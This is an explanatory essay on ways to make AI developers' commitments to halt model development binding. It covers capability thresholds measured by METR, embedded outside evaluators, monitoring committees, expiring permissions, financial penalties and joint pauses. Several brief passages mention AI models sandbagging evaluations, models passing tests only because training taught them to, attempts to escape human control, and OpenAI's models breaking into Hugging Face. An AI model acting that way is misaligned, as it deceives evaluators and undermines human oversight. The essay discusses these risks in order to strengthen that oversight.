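The effect of a power to block models depends on how capable the testers are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that a proposed check before release would bind "in proportion to" the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office.

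Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and a team of evaluators needs six weeks per model. A team that works 48 weeks a year can evaluate eight models, so evaluating all 20 takes two and a half teams. An agency with only two teams would finish 16 and have four left over. Under a rule like MONITOR's, the last of those four would wait about three extra months, and the queue would grow every year. Under a rule that lets developers continue unless told to stop, a fifth of the models would be released without evaluation.

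If models must wait for approval, a long queue is expensive and puts the agency under pressure to approve models it has barely tested. It also delays good models, including those that could find and repair security flaws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues that defenders will need very strong models because open-source ones, many of them Chinese, are only months behind. But if models may go ahead by default, a staff shortage in effect exempts them from review without anyone having to grant or explain a waiver.

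FRONTIER's supporters hope that private verifiers will provide the capacity. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted in a press release carried by Capitol Releases, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are held accountable for real-world outcomes. If developers are allowed to choose their verifiers, the verifiers will have the same reason to be lenient that the pollution auditors in Gujarat had. The Institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

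But what a government team does depends on the government's own interests. The Dutch state took most of the profit from the Groningen gas field and kept the field producing for years against its regulator's advice. The US treasury has no such share in AI companies' revenue, but a president who wants the industry to grow can leave the evaluators' posts empty. In September President Trump dismissed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

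## Proposals for making an AI developer's stop rule binding

Delaying a model for more than a few days costs a developer more than California's million-dollar fine, and Congress has not passed a law that would let an official stop a frontier model. Researchers, critics and developers have proposed other ways to make a stop rule binding, many of which need no new law. Each fixes a different part of the rule, and most work much better in combination.

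### A number in place of a description

OpenAI's framework describes a Critical ability to automate research partly as a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months, but it doesn't specify how to measure the speed. One proposal would replace this description with a rule that OpenAI halt when a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body.

METR already measures this quantity, which it calls the 50% time horizon. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in programming, and then gives the same tasks to the model. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a few minutes, and they fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve of this kind to the results:

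chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β reflects how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1, a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the model may finish the same task in minutes.

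Such a threshold would leave OpenAI's leadership much less room to argue about what it means. But the measurement is rough. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. If horizons double every three and a half months, as they roughly have lately, the interval covers about a year of progress.

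The rule therefore has to specify which part of the interval counts. One version would halt development when the central estimate reaches two months of work, or about 330 hours. A stricter version would halt it when the top of the interval reaches 330 hours, so a wider interval would mean an earlier halt. For Opus 4.5, the top was 4.2 times the central estimate. At that ratio, the stricter version would take effect at a central estimate of about 78 hours, roughly seven months before the first.

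Longer horizons are also harder to measure, because METR needs tasks that the model fails and has to time people doing them. Timing three people on each of 20 two-month tasks would take ten person-years of work.

The parties also have to agree early on which quantity to measure, because different measures of the same trend can give very different answers. Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate this autumn. Staff who used its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though it said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. These figures are compatible because they measure different things, but a company that chose among them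 afterwards could report whichever speed-up suited it. Small choices in handling the data matter too. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

A developer might also keep a model below a numerical threshold by not training it on the kinds of task in the test, and a model that recognises the test might deliberately do badly. The length of the tasks a model can complete also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A model that could do two months of bookkeeping would trigger the halt, while one that was very good at designing viruses might not. It would be safer to keep the written description as well and stop when either condition is met.

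### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In the September essay that called for a slowdown, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Both companies have since let evaluators in, on quite different terms:

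| | Anthropic, from 15 October | OpenAI, from 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Duration | Ongoing | Pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Access | An office, company hardware and internal systems, but no customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Selected models, records and staff, but not the company's internal chat |
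| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can publicly question the redactions | Varies; Transluce can't publish results about models used only in-house |
| Power to stop work | None | None |

The Anthropic terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the OpenAI terms from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements but thought they fell well short of Altman's promise. None of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list and is the most important one for a stop rule.

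METR's terms at Anthropic have improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. For METR's November study of research speed, Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the best evidence. The embedded team's contract limits redactions to categories agreed in advance. Newer evaluators still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

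METR takes no fees from AI companies and is funded by donations, though the companies give it free use of their models. METR's *Updates* records donation commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Other evaluators have closer financial ties. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture, which also evaluates Anthropic's models, have agreed to each put at least $1 billion into developing safeguards. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

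The pollution auditors in Gujarat feared losing the next fee, but an evaluator like METR has more reason to fear losing access. Some evidence suggests that this fear affects its work. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit. The two groups stood by their findings. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, by their own account, worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

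In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues against relying on METR, saying that it has too few staff, that its people are too close to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government, and the bank can't dismiss them.

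Even so, an evaluator with the right to publish can make a stop rule much more binding by raising p, the chance that somebody enforces the penalty. In the opening example, raising p from 10% to 50% cut the necessary penalty from 200 to 40. The evaluator only detects violations, so somebody else still has to impose the penalty. A draft bill that Anthropic has been promoting would link detection to a penalty, though the developer could still pay the evaluator. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, evaluators would have to report an imminent catastrophe to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would then ask a judge to halt the release.

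Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish it with their verdicts, so that other scientists can interpret it for themselves. This would also let outsiders spot an evaluator who was too friendly, much as the surprise visits did in Gujarat. But developers often redact this evidence.

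### A committee that sees the results first

In many large drug trials, the company paying for the trial isn't allowed to see the results while it is running. Patients get either the new drug or the standard treatment, and neither they nor the company know which. At set intervals, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians compares the two groups and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. This keeps the company's managers from interpreting early results in their own favour.

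The committee needs a threshold that allows for repeated looks. It measures the difference between the groups in standard errors, the typical size of a difference due to chance, and calls the result z. If a drug has no effect, z will be beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time. If the committee looks four times and stops at the first such result, the chance of a false finding rises to about 13%. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and comes down. With four equally spaced looks, the boundary at look number k is

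2.02 × √(4/k)

Suppose 15% of patients die on the standard treatment and 10% on the new drug. If n is the number of patients in each group and d is the share of all patients who have died, then

z = difference in death rates / √(2d(1 − d)/n)

| Look | Patients in each group | Deaths, standard / new | z | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 37 / 25 | 1.63 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 500 | 75 / 50 | 2.39 | 2.86 |
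| 3 | 750 | 112 / 75 | 2.89 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 1,000 | | | 2.02 |

At the second look, z is 2.39. That would be convincing in a trial with only one look, but it is below the boundary, so the trial continues. At the third look, z passes the boundary, and the committee recommends giving everyone the new drug.

This boundary is meant to prevent premature claims of success, so it is a poor model for detecting danger. If the 75 deaths at the second look had been among patients on the new drug and the 50 among those on the standard treatment, it would still have let the trial continue. Committees therefore often use a lower boundary for harm. A method by the statistician Stuart Pocock sets the boundary at 2.36 for all four looks, and would have stopped the trial of the harmful drug at the second. An AI developer that tests many versions of a model during training has a similar problem. If each of 20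 tests has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A boundary designed for all 20 tests could keep that chance low without making the early tests too insensitive.

The committee usually only recommends stopping, and the company decides. In December 2006 the committee for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer ended the trial at once and gave up the drug, after spending about $800 million on it. Such recommendations work largely because other people can punish a company for rejecting them. The company would have to explain itself to ethics boards and to a regulator that can suspend the trial, and patients' lawyers would have a written warning to show a court.

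No leading AI developer appears to have such a committee. The nearest equivalent is the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee. In 2025 OpenAI assured the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could hold back a release. One member, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the government's AI testing office, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that development should probably slow down now. But the committee relies on OpenAI's staff to produce the test results, and OpenAI's management sees them too.

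A drug company can run a trial without knowing which treatment is doing better, but an AI developer needs test results to improve its model. The developer could still give an outside committee control of the tests that decide whether to stop. The committee would write and run these tests and tell the developer only the decision, and the developer would keep its own tests for everyday work. Keeping the committee's questions secret would also make it harder to train a model to score just below the threshold.

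### Permission that runs out

OpenAI could put off declaring Astra Critical without losing anything, because development continued in the meantime. If permission to train a model expired automatically, delay would hurt the developer. The developer would have to produce a new safety case after a set period, a set amount of computing, or a large jump in test scores, and training would stop until a reviewer accepted the new case.

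OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts and its safety reviews go part of the way, but neither gives a training run an expiry date.

The main cost is false alarms. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects one safe run in twenty, and each rejection holds up work for two weeks. The table ignores the reviews that a stopped run would skip:

| Permission lasts | Chance of at least one needless stop in a year | Average time lost in a year | Average wait before a review can catch a new danger |
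|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 93% | 5.2 weeks | 3.5 days |
| 4 weeks | 49% | 1.3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 13 weeks | 19% | 0.4 weeks | 6.5 weeks |

With these numbers, renewing permission every four weeks would take up much less time than the six-week delay Anthropic chose for itself in November. Renewing it weekly would take up a lot of time, and reviewers who had to read a new safety case every week would probably stop reading it carefully.

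A harder problem is that nobody may know how to write a convincing safety case for a very capable model. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that a model may score well only because training taught it to pass the tests. A strict reviewer would then refuse every application, turning the default stop into a ban, which some people would welcome. A reviewer who worked for the developer, or answered to a government that wanted faster growth, would be more likely to lower the standard.

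A court could impose a default stop on a company that didn't volunteer for it. In late September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards. In the motion, he noted that OpenAI had said only the government could make it slow down, and he compared this to Ulysses asking to be tied to the mast. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz is unsure that the case has merit, and some critics object that such an order would violate free speech. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

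### Promises that cost money to break

A developer could also arrange its own penalty by depositing money with a bank and agreeing to lose it if an evaluator found that it had trained a model past the threshold. The smallest company covered by California's law would need a penalty of about $15 million to make a six-week delay worthwhile if the chance of enforcement were 50%. If it deposited that sum and earned 10 percentage points less on it than it could have earned by investing in its own business, making its promise credible would cost $1.5 million a year. It would get the $15 million back if it kept the promise.

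Unlike a fine, a deposit can be collected even if the company runs out of money, and nobody has to win a lawsuit to get it. But the bank holding the deposit needs a trigger it can recognise, which rules out a threshold like OpenAI's that depends on weighing all the evidence. The forfeited money should also go to somebody with no say in whether a breach occurred, so that the evaluator doesn't profit from reporting one. No leading developer seems to have made such a deposit.

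Insurance is a slightly more developed proposal. In the nineteenth century, American insurers sent engineers to inspect the steam boilers they covered, and could cancel the policy if an owner ignored the engineers' advice. An AI insurer could similarly make compliance with a stop threshold a condition of cover. Some specialist insurers already cover businesses against mistakes by AI agents, but in 2025 several large insurers asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary policies. No known policy requires a developer to halt training.

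Insurers also limit how much they will pay, which matters most for the worst disasters. In the opening example, the decider expected to lose 20 by continuing and 40 by stopping. With a 2% chance of disaster, compulsory insurance for another 500 of harm would raise the expected loss from continuing to only about 30. The policy would have to cover 1,000 instead of 500 to make the two losses equal, and the insurer would have to notice that the threshold had been passed before it could charge more.

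Customers could ask for the right to cancel their contracts if a developer broke its framework, and lenders could ask for the right to early repayment in the same case. No leading developer has published a contract with such a clause. Investors have some legal protection, because a company that sells shares can be sued for misleading statements, as Vale was over its dams. However, Anthropic's prospectus lists existential risks to humanity among its risk factors. Such a warning mostly protects the company, because investors who read it will find it harder to argue that they were misled.

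Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's board already have some power over such decisions, but it can be hard to use. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. That dispute was not about a stop threshold, but a board that wanted to halt a popular model against management's wishes could face the same revolt, especially if employees owned shares. The board would be more likely to succeed if employees had agreed to the threshold beforehand and could see the measurement themselves.

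### Stopping together

Much of the cost of stopping comes from rivals who keep going. Suppose that 30 of the 40 in the opening example is business lost to them. If everyone pauses at once, stopping costs each developer only 10, which is less than its expected loss of 20 from continuing. Each would prefer a joint pause to no pause, even without a penalty.

A joint pause is still fragile, because a developer that secretly carries on after the others have stopped can take the 30 from them, so cheating saves it 40. Suppose the pause is due to last six weeks and the 30 builds up evenly over that time. If an evaluator exposes the cheating after one week and the others resume work, the developer takes only 5 from them. Cheating then saves it 15, less than the expected loss of 20, so the pause holds. This is why Amodei put embedded evaluators first in his plan and coordination between companies second.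 There is a small precedent for using the same evaluator at several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies.

OpenAI's 2018 charter contained an early version of joint stopping. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter left OpenAI to judge whether this had happened, and OpenAI has never announced that it has.

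Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start an industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It would set rules for testing models before release, reporting incidents, and certifying outside auditors. The wallstreetcn report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that it would define how developers carry out the safety promises they have already made. That could fix one of the problems with OpenAI's halt clause, which is that OpenAI alone interprets it.

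The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and gets its money from them. But US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, a government agency approves its rules, and it can fine or expel members. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the AI companies plan to do without government oversight and haven't said what enforcement powers the new body would have. A developer that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. Meta is not expected to be covered at first, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination, according to *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Aidan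 Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

The accusation has legal weight because US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, and good intentions are a weak defence. An American engineers' society once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978 and held that competitors can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Agreeing on how to test a model is much safer legally than agreeing not to train one for three months. The White House reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved, but that doesn't exempt them from antitrust law.

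Congress could grant an exemption, or a regulator could order every developer to pause, in which case each would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination will need government support. Without it, a company can only act alone and hope that others follow. In September Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless OpenAI released one first or somebody else caught up. Because of the legal risk, he advised Anthropic not to announce this or commit to it. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether to wait without a promise from Anthropic.
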